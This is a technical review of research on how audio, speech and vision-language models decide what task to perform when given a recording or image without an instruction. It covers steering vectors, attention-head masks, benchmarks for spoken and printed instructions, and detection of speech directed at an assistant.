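Davidson and colleagues also traced when instruction vectors develop by comparing four versions of the language model OLMo 2 from successive stages of training. Vectors from examples already worked in the base version. Vectors from instructions improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training, then changed little in the final stage of reinforcement learning. Qwen2-Audio also went through supervised fine-tuning and preference training when it learned to work without a switch, so its representation of a mode may have developed during those stages too.

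### Task directions in speech models

Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Speech-Language Models*, looked for task vectors in Qwen2-Audio and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal. They played the model the same recordings with two sets of instructions. One set asked for the target task, for instance "transcribe the given speech", and the other asked for different tasks, such as a summary or a translation. At the last token of the prompt, they averaged the activations for each set and subtracted:

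r = mean(target instructions) − mean(other instructions)

Because the recordings are the same in both averages, the speakers' voices and words should cancel, leaving a direction that represents the task. The researchers then gave the model a new recording and no instruction, and at one layer added a multiple of r to each token's activation h:

h_new = h + α · r

They found the best layer and the best strength α by trying combinations on a small set of training recordings. For Qwen2-Audio, the layers that worked were 10 to 16 of 32. These are somewhat earlier than the layer where Idefics2's activations began to decode to task words, perhaps because the model needs enough remaining layers to process the change.

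| Qwen2-Audio's task | Instruction | Direction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing clean speech (WER, lower is better) | 2.94% | 6.03% | 2.52% |
| Transcribing harder speech (WER, lower is better) | 5.66% | 10.2% | 5.16% |
| Recognising emotion (accuracy) | 70.0% | 63.2% | 74.2% |
| Captioning sounds (overlap with human captions) | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

The direction was enough to select the task, since a model that makes about six errors per hundred words is clearly transcribing. Many of the remaining errors occurred because the model often wrote the correct transcript and then made up a continuation. The direction therefore didn't convey that a transcript ends with the speech, but an instruction did. Using both worked better than using either alone on every task except captioning.

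There the direction did best by itself. Baroudi and colleagues attribute this to the direction strengthening Qwen2-Audio's existing tendency to describe a recording when it has no instruction. Phi-4-Multimodal showed no such advantage, scoring 0.06 with the direction and 0.18 with an instruction.

### Selecting a task by switching heads off

Switching off parts of a network, instead of adding a vector to its activations, can also make a model perform a task. In *Heads up! Large Language Models Can Perform Tasks Without Your Instruction*, Han, Zeng and colleagues (2025) switched off selected attention heads in text models, and the models performed specific tasks with no instruction and no change to their parameters. They report that removing the heads a task did not need also improved performance in some cases. They call the groups of remaining heads "functional pathways".

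Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AHAMask*, applied the method to audio-language models. In an ordinary model, the output of head j in layer i is

Y(i,j) = softmax( Q · Kᵀ / √d ) · V

Q, K and V are three versions of the layer's input, each multiplied by a different matrix. Comparing Q with K gives the weights, V is the content that the head passes on, and d is the number of dimensions the head uses. The layer adds up the outputs of its heads, after multiplying each by another matrix, W(i,j). AHAMask puts a switch in front of each term:

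output of layer i = Σ_j m(i,j) · Y(i,j) · W(i,j)

Each m(i,j) is 1 if the head is on and 0 if it is off. The mask is the set of all these values, and it is the same for every recording. Even if every head in a layer is off, information still passes through, because each layer adds its result to its input.

To train a mask, Guo and colleagues gave the frozen model recordings with the correct outputs and no instructions, and adjusted only the switches. Gradient descent works by making small changes, which an on-off switch doesn't allow, so they used a technique called Gumbel-Sigmoid:

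- Each head has an adjustable number, M. At every training step, the program adds random noise G to it and switches the head on if M + G is at least 0.
- To decide how to change M, training pretends that the switch had the smooth value σ((M + G) / τ), where σ is the sigmoid function. The temperature τ falls during training, which makes this value more like a real switch.
- After training there is no more noise, and a head is on if M is at least 0.

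Every M starts near 4, where noise almost never switches a head off. When M is 0, noise switches the head off in about 37% of steps, so training continues to sample both on and off for heads whose setting is not yet settled.

SALMONN, one of the tested models, has 1,600 heads in its language model, so its mask takes up 200 bytes at one bit per head. Qwen2-Audio has 1,024 heads.

| Model and task | Heads on | Instruction | Mask only | Random mask |
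|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN, clean speech (WER) | 1,525 | 2.10% | 2.10% | 21.36% |
| SALMONN, emotion (accuracy) | 1,146 | 69.70% | 70.02% | 0% |
| Qwen2-Audio-Instruct, clean speech (WER) | 653 | 3.65% | 2.99% | 164.67% |
| Qwen2-Audio-Instruct, emotion (accuracy) | 735 | 64.46% | 70.99% | 0% |
| Qwen2-Audio base model, clean speech (WER) | 726 | 1.77% | 3.11% | 192.90% |

With 75 attention heads turned off and no instruction, SALMONN transcribed clean speech as well as it did when Guo and colleagues instructed it to transcribe. These models are sensitive to how an instruction is worded, so the comparison depends on the wording used. Random masks that left the same number of heads on failed, so the effect depends on which heads are off. Masks did not transfer between models. Qwen2-Audio-Instruct has the same architecture as its base model, but its word error rate was 156.87% with the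 base model's mask.

Masks also worked for combined tasks that the models often got wrong when instructed. When asked for a transcript followed by the speaker's gender, separated by a vertical bar, SALMONN produced that format for 16% of recordings, compared with 98% when a mask was used.

### The crying speaker

In one test recording, a woman says "I know, I know" while crying. Guo and colleagues ranked SALMONN's heads by how strongly the emotion mask favoured them, then switched them on in that order without giving the model an instruction.

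| Heads on | Output |
|---|---|
| 320 | Meaningless symbols |
| 847 | Nothing |
| 848 to 862 | "Happy" |
| 863 to 872 | "Neutral" |
| 873 to 1,429 | "Sad" |
| 1,430 to 1,579 | "Someone is crying." |
| 1,580 | "I know." |
| 1,593 | "I know, I know." |

The recording and the model's parameters are the same in every case. With 848 heads, the model names the wrong emotion, which is an ordinary mistake in the right mode. With 873, it names the right one. With 1,430, it gives an accurate description, and with 1,593, an accurate transcript, but both are mode errors if the user wanted the emotion.

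The output changed from "Sad" to "Someone is crying" when a single extra head was turned on. That head's effect depends on the 1,429 already on, so it isn't a switch for description by itself. The order in which the heads were turned on comes from training on emotion labels, so the last ones are those ranked least useful for naming emotions. A ranking from a transcription mask might produce a different sequence of outputs. The example is also a single recording, which Guo and colleagues chose as an illustration.

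### Does a model select its mode this way on its own?

A trained mask shows that switching off certain heads can make the model perform a task. In normal use, however, all the heads stay on. SALMONN transcribes on request with all 1,600 heads on, so the instruction must work by changing what the heads compute.

Different masks can also work for the same task. Guo and colleagues trained three masks for recognising a speaker's gender, all with a penalty for each head left on, and changed only the random starting point. The masks kept 299, 319 and 300 heads and all scored about 98%, but the second and third each differed from the first in roughly 100 heads. The 230 heads common to all three scored 98.05% on their own. An earlier mask trained without the penalty kept 1,259 heads and reached exactly the same accuracy. At most one of these masks could match the set of heads that the model normally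 uses, and possibly none does.

The text models in *Causal Head Gating* behaved similarly. Nam and colleagues trained their gates ten times for each model and task. Overall, 84% of heads clearly helped or hindered in at least one run, but only a small fraction did so in every run. The researchers conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active.

A mask can also pick up features of its training data along with the task. SALMONN's transcription mask was trained on audiobook recordings. On TED talks, its WER was 4.01%, compared with 3.65% for the instructed model. A mask trained on audiobooks and other speech reached 3.67%, so the first mask had apparently learned something closer to transcribing audiobooks than to transcribing speech in general.

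A mask may even add an ability that an instruction can't bring out. When asked whether two recordings came from the same speaker, the Qwen2-Audio base model scored 49%, which is about chance for a yes-or-no question. With a mask, it scored 86%. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the base model already had the ability but misinterpreted the request, or whether training the mask built a new method out of existing parts. The second is possible because training used more than 500,000 labelled pairs and could choose among so many combinations of heads.

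The directions that Baroudi and colleagues found are better evidence of what happens in normal use, because they come from activations the model itself produced when it received an instruction. But they don't show what happens when a recording arrives without one. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give the model the same ambiguous recording many times, with no instruction and some randomness in the output, so that it sometimes replied and sometimes transcribed. If the model's activations before the first word of output predicted which it would do, and adding or subtracting the direction reversed the choice, the direction would be part of how the model selects a mode.

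### Which cues a model needs to recognise a task

Researchers can also study the inference by giving a model examples instead of an instruction and then removing parts of them. In a simple case, Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, gave the model SpiritLM a written sentence followed by a marker for speech. Without an example, it tended to continue the text in an expressive voice. After one example of a sentence and its spoken version, it was much more likely to read the new sentence aloud, even though the two sentences had no words in common. A second example helped a little more, and further ones did not.

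This ability depended on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Disabling the strongest of them left SpiritLM unable to learn the task from examples at all. Doubling the speed of the example speech also made the model much worse at the task, but changing its pitch and loudness had little effect.

SpiritLM had few tasks to choose from, because the markers already told it to turn text into speech. Piao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Demonstrations Fail*, studied the harder case in which the input is a recording and the output is text. They tested six audio-language models on transcription, emotion, gender and general questions about audio, with up to eight examples in the prompt. Each example contained a recording and an answer in a particular format, such as capital letters. The researchers removed the written cues in three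 stages:

1. The prompt states both the task and the format.
2. It states only the task, so the model has to infer the format from the answers.
3. It states neither, leaving only recordings and answers. The general questions drop out here, since nobody can answer a question that isn't there.

The table shows how often each model used the right format on the other three tasks, averaged over one to eight examples.

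| Model | Task and format stated | Only task stated | Neither stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 58% | 32% | 44% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 99% | 69% | 67% |
| BLSP-Emo | 98% | 91% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 94% | 80% | 89% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 98% | 90% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 100% | 81% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 99% | 78% | 83% |

Without the format instruction, every model used the right format less often, but accuracy on the task stayed about the same. This was true even of models that followed instructions well, such as DeSTA2.5-Audio, whose rate of correct formatting fell by 29 percentage points.

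When the task description was also removed, most models got better at the format but worse at the task. Piao and colleagues suggest that the varied wording of the descriptions had distracted the models from the pattern in the answers. Accuracy fell especially sharply for DeSTA2.5-Audio on transcription and for Qwen2-Audio on gender. The decline mostly disappeared when the example answers included written reasoning, which can reveal the task in words.

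Format compliance is a poor measure of mode selection, because a model can use the required capitals and still give the wrong kind of answer. The drop in accuracy is more relevant, although it combines mode errors with errors in recognizing the audio. Two further experiments, on Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal, help explain the drop.

In the first experiment, the researchers shuffled the answers so that each recording was paired with another recording's answer. Accuracy on emotion hardly changed, and accuracy on gender fell only for Qwen2.5-Omni when there were many examples. Transcription became clearly worse. In the second experiment, they prevented the model from attending to parts of the examples. Hiding the answers reduced accuracy on emotion and gender to almost zero. Hiding the recordings usually did much less damage, but for transcription, hiding either the answers or the recordings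 greatly increased the word error rate (WER).

Piao and colleagues take this as evidence that models mostly use examples to learn the format and the possible answers, and hardly learn how answers relate to recordings. But a model may need only the answers to recognise a mode. From a list such as "SAD, HAPPY, ANGRY", it can infer that it should name an emotion, even when each label is wrong. A list of sentences is more ambiguous because the sentences could be transcripts, replies or translations, and the model can tell which only by comparing them with the recordings. Shuffling removes that evidence, so a model that uses it should do worse at transcription, as both models did.

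The researchers left out one condition, in which the model receives a recording with no description or examples, because they considered the task undefined. An assistant faces that condition when someone sends it only a recording.

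## What do speech models do with a recording and no instruction?

Guo and colleagues tested models on recordings with no instruction, a condition that Piao and colleagues left out. As a baseline for their attention-head masks, they ran the models unmasked and scored the output as if they had asked for a particular task. They tested SALMONN, the Qwen2-Audio base model, and Qwen2-Audio-Instruct, which Qwen tuned from that base model to follow instructions and chat. Each cell below gives the score with a written instruction, then the score without one.

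| Task | SALMONN | Qwen2-Audio-Instruct | Qwen2-Audio base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing clean speech (WER) | 2.1% → 12.0% | 3.7% → 218.0% | 1.8% → 99.9% |
| Transcribing harder speech (WER) | 5.0% → 17.2% | 6.6% → 234.8% | 3.9% → 99.6% |
| Naming the speaker's gender (accuracy) | 96.8% → 0% | 91.0% → 0% | 72.4% → 0% |
| Naming the emotion (accuracy) | 69.7% → 0% | 64.5% → 0.2% | 56.3% → 0% |
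| Same speaker or not (accuracy) | 93.5% → 0% | 79.0% → 0% | 49.2% → 0% |
| Captioning sounds (METEOR) | 20.6 → 14.9 | 16.0 → 12.9 | 12.3 → 1.2 |
| Translating English into Chinese (BLEU) | 34.5 → 15.1 | 37.3 → 0.5 | 45.0 → 0.2 |

METEOR and BLEU measure how closely an output matches human captions and translations, and higher is better for both. For WER, lower is better.

The scores for gender, emotion and speaker identity are weak evidence of what the models can hear. A model that guessed would get about half the genders right, so a score of 0% means the models weren't naming a gender. This is unsurprising, because nothing in a recording suggests that its sender wants a one-word label.

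The transcription scores are more informative because they are measured on LibriSpeech's audiobook readings, in which nobody is talking to an assistant. Someone who sends such a recording might want a transcript, a summary or a description of the voice, but probably doesn't want the assistant to reply to the narrator.

### How an error rate can exceed 100%

Suppose the narrator reads, "He never spoke of it again," and the model responds, "That sounds like a painful memory. Would you like to tell me more today?" The response has 14 words, and none of them match the six in the transcript. The scoring program therefore counts 6 substitutions and 8 insertions, so the WER is 14/6, or 233%.

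For a six-word transcript, an empty response would need six deletions and score exactly 100%. Any response of one to six wrong words would get the same score. Only a response longer than the transcript can score above 100%, and its WER can't exceed its word count divided by the transcript's. Figures of 218% and 235% therefore suggest that Qwen2-Audio-Instruct typically wrote more than twice as many words as the narrator spoke.

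### What the three models probably did

Without an instruction, SALMONN must still have transcribed most of the audiobook speech, since its word error rate (WER) on clean speech was about 12%. A response with none of the spoken words has a WER of at least 100%, so SALMONN can have given such responses for at most about 12% of the clean speech, measured in words. Typing the instruction in capital letters also raised its WER to 12%.

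Without an instruction, SALMONN sometimes translates or describes a recording instead of transcribing it. In the translation test, the speech was English and the correct answers were Chinese, so English transcripts would have scored close to zero. SALMONN scored 15.1, which means it translated many of the recordings. It also described recordings of everyday sounds well enough to keep most of its captioning score.

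One possible explanation is that SALMONN infers the task from the kind of recording. Guo and colleagues note that its training covered all these tasks. If audiobook readings usually came with transcripts, and recordings like those in the translation test often came with Chinese translations, the model could have learned to associate each kind of sound with a task. That would be a form of mode selection, but one based on how researchers label their data sets rather than on what a user is likely to want. Guo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

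Qwen2-Audio-Instruct most likely replied to the recordings as if they were chat messages. Guo and colleagues put each recording into the model's chat template, which marks it as the user's turn in a conversation. The input had no text, as in Qwen's voice chat example, and a model that treats the absence of text as a cue to reply would answer the narrator. *LLaSO* (Sun, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behavior in other speech models, even when a typed instruction asked for a transcript.

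However, the scores don't prove that the model chatted. A long description of the narrator's voice would produce the same WER as a long reply, and so would a perfect transcript followed by more than two words of commentary for every word spoken. The model's captioning score fell only from 16.0 to 12.9, so it evidently described many of the everyday sounds without being asked, and it may have described some of the narrators too. Guo and colleagues publish no sample outputs from these runs. The closest example is SALMONN's transcript of the crying speaker, produced with nearly all of its heads on.

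The base model probably wrote very little. Its word error rate was within half a point of 100% on both sets of recordings, as it would be if most responses were empty. Responses of the right length with the wrong words could give a similar rate, but the captioning score of 1.2 makes that less likely, because almost any English sentence shares a few words with a caption. In pre-training, a written prompt had always specified what this model should produce from the recording, so without one it may have stopped with little or no output.

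The same recordings led to three different default behaviours. Training is an obvious cause, since the two versions of Qwen2-Audio have the same architecture. But only the Instruct version received the chat template, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the template from that of the extra training.

Researchers sometimes rely on a model's default response to audio. To caption video clips, *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) gives a model the pictures with a written request, but supplies the sound in a chat template with no text. This works if the model describes whatever it hears. A model that behaved as Qwen2-Audio-Instruct probably did would reply to people talking in the clips instead of captioning them.

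### Spoken questions mixed with other sounds

People who talk to an assistant usually ask for something, and the same recording may contain the sound they are asking about, as in the keyboard example. The model then has to find the command in the audio and apply it to the rest of the recording.

*SOLLA* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a model built for this situation. It has the usual encoder, connector and language model, with the encoder taken from Whisper. It also has an audio tagging module, which condenses the recording into a single vector and learns to predict which sounds are present, such as waves or a dog. The language model also receives this vector.

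SOLLA also transcribes the spoken question before answering it. For a recording of the sea in which someone asks about waves, the target output is "Transcription: Are there waves? Answer: Yes, the sound you are hearing is of waves." The transcript separates the command from the content because it contains the question but not the sound of the sea. The model then has the command in text when it starts its answer, much as if the user had typed it.

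To test the model, Ao and colleagues made a benchmark called SA-Eval. They took recordings from six existing test sets for naming sounds, captioning them and answering questions about them, and added synthetic voices speaking the instructions. At the easy level, the voice and the sound don't overlap and are about equally loud. At the hard level, they overlap, and the sound is 7 to 13 decibels louder than the voice.

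| Model | Naming a sound, easy | Naming a sound, hard | Answering questions, easy | Answering questions, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.7% | 4.8% | 45.8% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio, voice chat | 10.9% | 18.3% | 45.7% | 34.3% |
| SOLLA without tagging or transcript | 53.4% | 53.7% | 61.7% | 54.8% |
| SOLLA | 53.8% | 53.5% | 62.1% | 55.4% |

Most of SOLLA's large lead over GPT-4o and Qwen2-Audio seems to come from familiarity with the material rather than from its design. Ao and colleagues trained SOLLA on the training portions of the same data sets, and a fifth of its spoken instructions for captioning and naming sounds came from SA-Eval. The version with the same training but without the tagging module and the transcript scored almost as well.

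Ao and colleagues also checked on one of the data sets whether the models followed the spoken instruction, which comes closer to measuring mode errors. At the easy level, SOLLA always did, with or without the transcript. At the hard level, it followed 98.9% of instructions with the transcript and 98.3% without. A model with the right training can thus almost always pick out a spoken command, even under much louder noise. Most of SOLLA's wrong answers must have other causes, such as mistaking one sound for another.

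Qwen2-Audio unexpectedly got better at naming sounds when the question was harder to hear. When it couldn't make out the question, it may have described the recording instead, and the description named the sound. Describing the recording wouldn't help with specific questions, where its accuracy fell by 11 points. Ao and colleagues don't examine this, and they don't report how often either outside model replied without addressing the sound.

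Every SA-Eval recording contains an instruction to the model, so always looking for one would never be a mistake. In most of the recordings, the instruction is also the only speech that matters, which makes it easy to distinguish from the content.

### When the command and the content are both speech

The content can also be speech. A user might ask, "Is the thing I describe next alive or not?" and then describe it, or ask for the sentiment of a message and then read the message aloud. Both parts are spoken in one recording, so the model has to work out where the command ends.

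Sun and colleagues included recordings of this kind in the LLaSO benchmark. In its audio-only format, the model hears both the instruction and the material. In the two other formats, either the instruction or the material is typed. The researchers tested 11 models, and a small version of GPT-4o graded the answers to open questions from 1 to 5. These are the averages for eight of the models:

| Model | Typed instruction, spoken material | Spoken instruction, typed material | Audio only |
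|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 3.35 | 3.03 | 3.08 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.05 | 2.95 | 2.97 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 2.82 | 2.89 | 2.59 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 2.72 | 2.49 | 2.70 |
| SALMONN | 2.60 | 2.35 | 1.50 |
| LLaSO-Base | 2.58 | 2.70 | 1.93 |
| Llama-Omni | 2.58 | 2.51 | 2.37 |
| Mini-Omni2 | 1.65 | 1.41 | 1.67 |

Ten of the 11 models scored lower with audio alone than with typed instructions, although several differences are small. The formats also use different questions, which could account for part of each difference.

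SALMONN's large drop is hard to dismiss. The model did fairly well when only the instruction was spoken, so it could understand spoken instructions to some extent. It seems to struggle mainly when the instruction and the material are in the same recording. LLaSO-Base, the researchers' own model, shows the same pattern even though its training included audio-only examples.

SALMONN's errors in this format were often conversational replies, such as refusals, requests for clarification or claims that the recording was empty. Its response to one complete task was "What is the answer to the question?" Sun and colleagues attribute these errors to SALMONN's training, which included only about 20,000 spoken questions. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, SALMONN transcribed most speech, so a model's default mode can evidently change with the kind of speech in the recording.

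Sun and colleagues noticed that the models whose scores varied least between formats were mostly ones that generate text and speech together, alternately or in parallel. They suggest that this kind of training brings text and speech closer together inside the model. But the evidence is a comparison of 11 models that differ in many other ways, and some of the most consistent ones, such as Mini-Omni2, did badly in every format.

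### Is the speech meant for the assistant?

A device that is always listening also picks up conversations, phone calls and television, so it has to determine whether anyone is talking to it before it can determine how to respond. Many products avoid this problem with a button or a wake word such as "Hey Siri". *Hey Dashboard!* (2025), a voice guide to data displays, started with a wake word but switched to a button that users hold down while they speak, because the system sometimes responded to background discussions.

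Without such a signal, the device has to classify whether an utterance is meant for the assistant, a task called device-directed speech detection. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) traces the problem to work by Shriberg and colleagues on "learning when to listen". It also cites a detector by Wagner and colleagues that uses a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to combine the sound, the words and signals from the speech recogniser. That detector has an equal error rate of 6.5%, which means that it misses 6.5% of commands and mistakenly accepts 6.5% of other speech when its threshold is set to make the two rates equal.

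General-purpose models do much worse on a test designed to be difficult. In *Omni Demand Understanding*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models everyday scenes and asked whether the user wanted something from the assistant. They scripted the scenes, produced most of them synthetically and had 30 actors record the rest. In some scenes, someone said something that sounded like a request, but nobody wanted anything from the assistant. The researchers discarded scripts for these scenes if the words alone made it obvious that there was no request.

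With audio alone, Gemini 3.7 Flash wrongly found a request in 16.0% of the scenes that had none. The rate was 55.3% for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, 63.4% for OpenAI's voice model GPT-Realtime-2 and 97.5% for video-SALMONN 2+. Gemini also had the best score for telling scenes with requests from scenes without them, so its low rate didn't come from rejecting everything. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite was the best at working out what users wanted, but it found a request in 80.7% of the scenes without one. Understanding a request and recognising who it is for are therefore partly separate abilities.

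Requests to another person and speech from a television or other background source were among the hardest kinds. Questions, commands and complaints caused the most false alarms, while mentions of something an assistant can do caused fewer. Chen and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on wording. A comparison with GPT-5.4 supports this conclusion. Given only a transcript, it wrongly found a request in 40.4% of the scenes. Eleven of the 14 models that received the audio did worse, even though the sound contains clues to who is speaking and where the speech comes from.

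These rates measure one part of mode selection, the choice of whether to respond, and don't carry over directly to everyday use. The scenes are harder than ordinary background talk, which raises the rates. But the models had written instructions to consider whether a request was present, and an assistant without them might not consider it at all.

In *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?*, Xin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models respond to videos with speech instead of classifying them. The models could either answer or output a marker for silence. Some videos came in pairs that differed in one respect, so that the model should answer one and stay silent for the other. When the user withdrew the request in one of the videos, the five best models made the same decision for both in only 8.4% of pairs. When people were talking to each other in one of the videos, the models made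 the same decision for both in 71.1% of pairs, mostly because they answered both times.

Gemini 4 Argon made the same decision in 5 of the 18 pairs with people talking to each other (27.8%), and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 16 (88.9%), although their overall scores were nearly equal. The percentages are rough because there were so few pairs, but the difference is large.

Two other results from this study fit the earlier findings on training and typed text. The 7-billion-parameter version of video-SALMONN 2+ mostly described the scene instead of answering, which Xin and colleagues link to its training on captions. The 72-billion-parameter version gave no response to most videos, so two models with similar training can still have different defaults. Adding the spoken request as text improved the scores of 27 of the 30 model configurations and helped the weakest most, presumably because the text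 made it clear that there was a request and what it was.

Knowing when to stay silent is harder in a group conversation, where the assistant has to follow what everyone says but respond only to some of it. *Duplex-MPE* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open speech systems that can listen while they talk. Each system heard a spoken explanation of its role as an assistant called Aria, then a synthetic conversation among three or four people, one of whom eventually asked Aria for something. The systems received no transcript and no labels showing who was speaking or when a turn ended.

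MiniCPM-o 4.5 stayed silent, or gave only a brief acknowledgement, in 93% of the turns that weren't requests to Aria. PersonaPlex did so in 4%. Both spoke after nearly all the requests, so they would have looked equally good on a test with only requests. Freeze-Omni stayed silent in 82% of the turns that called for silence, but it spoke after only about 4% of the requests.

Ma and colleagues also made two versions of every conversation, one where the speaker used Aria's name and one where only the context showed who the request was for. Given the transcripts, Gemini 3.1 Pro responded to 94.7% of requests with the name and 30.4% of those without it. For the eight speech systems, the difference was never more than 1.2 percentage points. Some may have inferred from context that the request was for Aria, but a system that talks all the time would show the same small difference. MiniCPM-o seems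 to have used context somewhat, because it spoke after 94% of requests without the name but started speaking after only 4% of requests to other people or devices. But fewer than half of its answers were correct.

The same model did far worse in Chen and colleagues' test, where it wrongly found a request in 74.5% of the audio-only scenes. Their scenes were deliberately misleading, and the model had to give a written judgement about a clip. In the group conversations, it was given a full exchange along with its name and role, and only had to choose whether to speak. The tests differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most, but a model's false-alarm rate in one setting is a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

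## What do vision models do with an image and no question?

An image sent without a prompt may still contain a question. If a pupil photographs a page of homework, the assistant can read the exercise and work out what to do, provided it treats the printed words as an instruction. Someone who sends a photograph of a rash, with no words in it, might want to know what the rash is, whether to see a doctor, or how to describe it in a message to one, and there is little in the picture to show which.

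Models are easier to test on images that contain a printed question, because researchers can check the response against the question's answer. When an image has no question, there is no single right response, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

### Why description may be the default

Many vision models respond to a bare image by describing it, and their training may explain why. Developers usually begin by training on images paired with captions. LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, went through such a stage, in which the images came with variously worded requests for a short description. Because the output in these examples is always a caption, however the request is worded, the model can learn to ignore the request and caption every picture. Instruction tuning later teaches it other responses, but if each of those examples includes a typed question, nothing corrects the habit for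 pictures that arrive alone.

Some of the earlier findings fit this account. The versions of DeSTA2 that learned from captions kept captioning regardless of the instruction, and Xin and colleagues linked the scene descriptions of video-SALMONN 2+ to its caption training. Jiang, An and colleagues (2025), in *VoQA*, mostly blame the second cause, the lack of image-only examples in instruction tuning. None of these researchers trained the same vision model with and without a captioning stage, so it is unknown how much each cause contributes. The second cause is easy to test by adding the missing examples.

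### Instructions printed in the picture

The problem first received a systematic test in *Text as Images* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took eight existing test sets and compared three ways of giving the instruction:

- Typed: the model receives the picture and a typed instruction, as usual.
- Mixed: the instruction appears as text below the picture, and a typed sentence such as "Answer the question in the image" points to it.
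- Image only: the instruction appears in the picture, and nothing is typed.

These are the scores out of 100 on MM-Vet, a set of open questions about images. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, answered only 21 of the questions in this comparison.

| Model | Typed | Mixed | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 66.7 | 54.4 | 63.5 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 41.1 | 26.2 | 13.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 35.4 | 14.8 | 14.6 |
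| InstructBLIP | 22.9 | 12.5 | 4.4 |

GPT-4V did nearly as well without typed text, while the open models lost more than half of their scores.

The mixed setting, which adds a typed instruction to the image, helps to show why. On OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, Qwen-VL-Chat, InstructBLIP and the smaller LLaVA-1.5 all scored below 0.1% with the image only. An instruction to answer the question in the image in a word or phrase raised their scores to 30.8%, 25.4% and 14.3%. The instruction contains no information about the question, so many of the failures must have been mode errors, or at least answers in an unusable form. The models still fell well short of the 47% to 58% they reached with a typed question, so choosing the wrong mode wasn't their only problem.

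Reading ability accounted for part of the rest. Li and colleagues showed LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4V 30 images that contained only an instruction and asked what the text was. GPT-4V read nearly all of them correctly. LLaVA-1.5 recognised many of the words but often changed the meaning. In a separate example, the picture showed a man with a teddy bear on his back and a printed question about the toy. Asked "What is the text in the image?", LLaVA-1.5 made a mode error despite the typed question, describing the man, the teddy bear and the church around them.

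In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-4V's score on MathVista, which tests mathematics in pictures, fell from 46.1% to 12.8% when the model received only the image. GPT-4o, added in a later revision of the paper, fell from 56.2% to 19.7%. The scoring was strict about the form of the answer, which may account for some of the drop. Li and colleagues call both models robust to where the instruction appears, which is too generous for MathVista, one of their eight test sets.

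### What models did instead of answering

*VoQA*, from May 2025, turned the image-only setting into a benchmark with more than 134,000 pictures. Jiang and colleagues wrote each question onto the picture like a watermark, in a smooth area and a contrasting colour to make it legible. They sorted the responses of open models into four types: answering the question, repeating it, describing the picture while mentioning the question, and describing the picture as if the question weren't there.

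One picture of roadworks has the question "Where will these things eventually be seen?" written on it. InternVL2.5 described the construction site and quoted the question as part of the scene. BLIP-3 described the text as overlaid on the image. LLaVA and a smaller relative, TinyLLaVA, described the site and didn't mention the question. InternVL2.5 and BLIP-3 had evidently read the question, but they described it as part of the image instead of answering it.

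The scores were accordingly very low. On VQAv2, a large set of everyday questions about photographs, LLaVA got 0.2% right, against 78.5% with typed questions. It got 50.5% on POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, but a model could get this score without answering any of the questions. The scoring only checked whether the response contained "no" or "not", so a caption with neither word would count as a "yes", which is the right answer to about half of the questions.

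Typed hints telling the model to find and answer the question helped only slightly, whereas Li and colleagues saw large gains on OK-VQA. The models and test sets differ, and a watermark may be harder to read than a line of text below the picture.

Jiang and colleagues then trained three models on image-only examples and compared three targets: the answer alone, the question followed by the answer, and the question followed by a marker word and the answer. In the roadworks example, the third target is the question, then "ASSISTANT", then "Road". The table gives accuracy on VQAv2.

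| Model | Before training | Answer | Question and answer | Question, marker and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaVA (0.5B) | 0.2% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2-VL (2B) | 11.6% | 75.9% | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 0.2% | 47.5% | 53.1% | 53.2% |

Training on answers alone produced most of the gain. It stopped the models from captioning pictures and repeating questions, which supports the view that they had lacked such examples. Most of the remaining errors were ordinary mistakes, such as answers that had little to do with the question.

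Having the model write out the question before answering addresses those problems, just as SOLLA transcribes a spoken question before answering it. Without a marker between question and answer, the models sometimes blended the two or left the answer out. The marker's meaning doesn't matter, since "CAT" worked as well as "ASSISTANT". On science questions, LLaVA did better when trained on answers alone, scoring 23.1% compared with 12.8% when trained with the question and marker.

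Every image in *VoQA* contains a question meant for the model, so answering the printed question is always correct. The benchmark therefore can't show whether the trained models would also answer a question on a poster that someone had photographed for its design.

### When printed text disturbs the model's vision

A model can also score low on a printed question because adding the question to the image damages what the model sees. Wang, Wang and Cai (2025) controlled for this in *Cure or Poison?* by adding a white strip below every picture. They either printed the question in the strip or left the strip blank and typed the question. They used 1,000 of the harder questions from POPE, which ask about objects that would be plausible in the scene.

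| Input | Qwen2.5-VL | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed question | 80.2% | 74.4% | 84.0% |
| Typed question, blank strip | 80.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% |
| Question typed and printed | 83.0% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| Printed question, nothing typed | 84.3% | – | – |
| Printed question, typed instruction to answer it | 82.1% | 54.0% | 55.0% |

The blank strip made almost no difference, so the effects come from the text. Qwen2.5-VL answered printed questions without being told to, and was slightly more accurate on them than on typed questions. When the researchers printed a request for a detailed description, the share of the model's captions that mentioned an object not in the picture fell from 32.3% to 24.7%.

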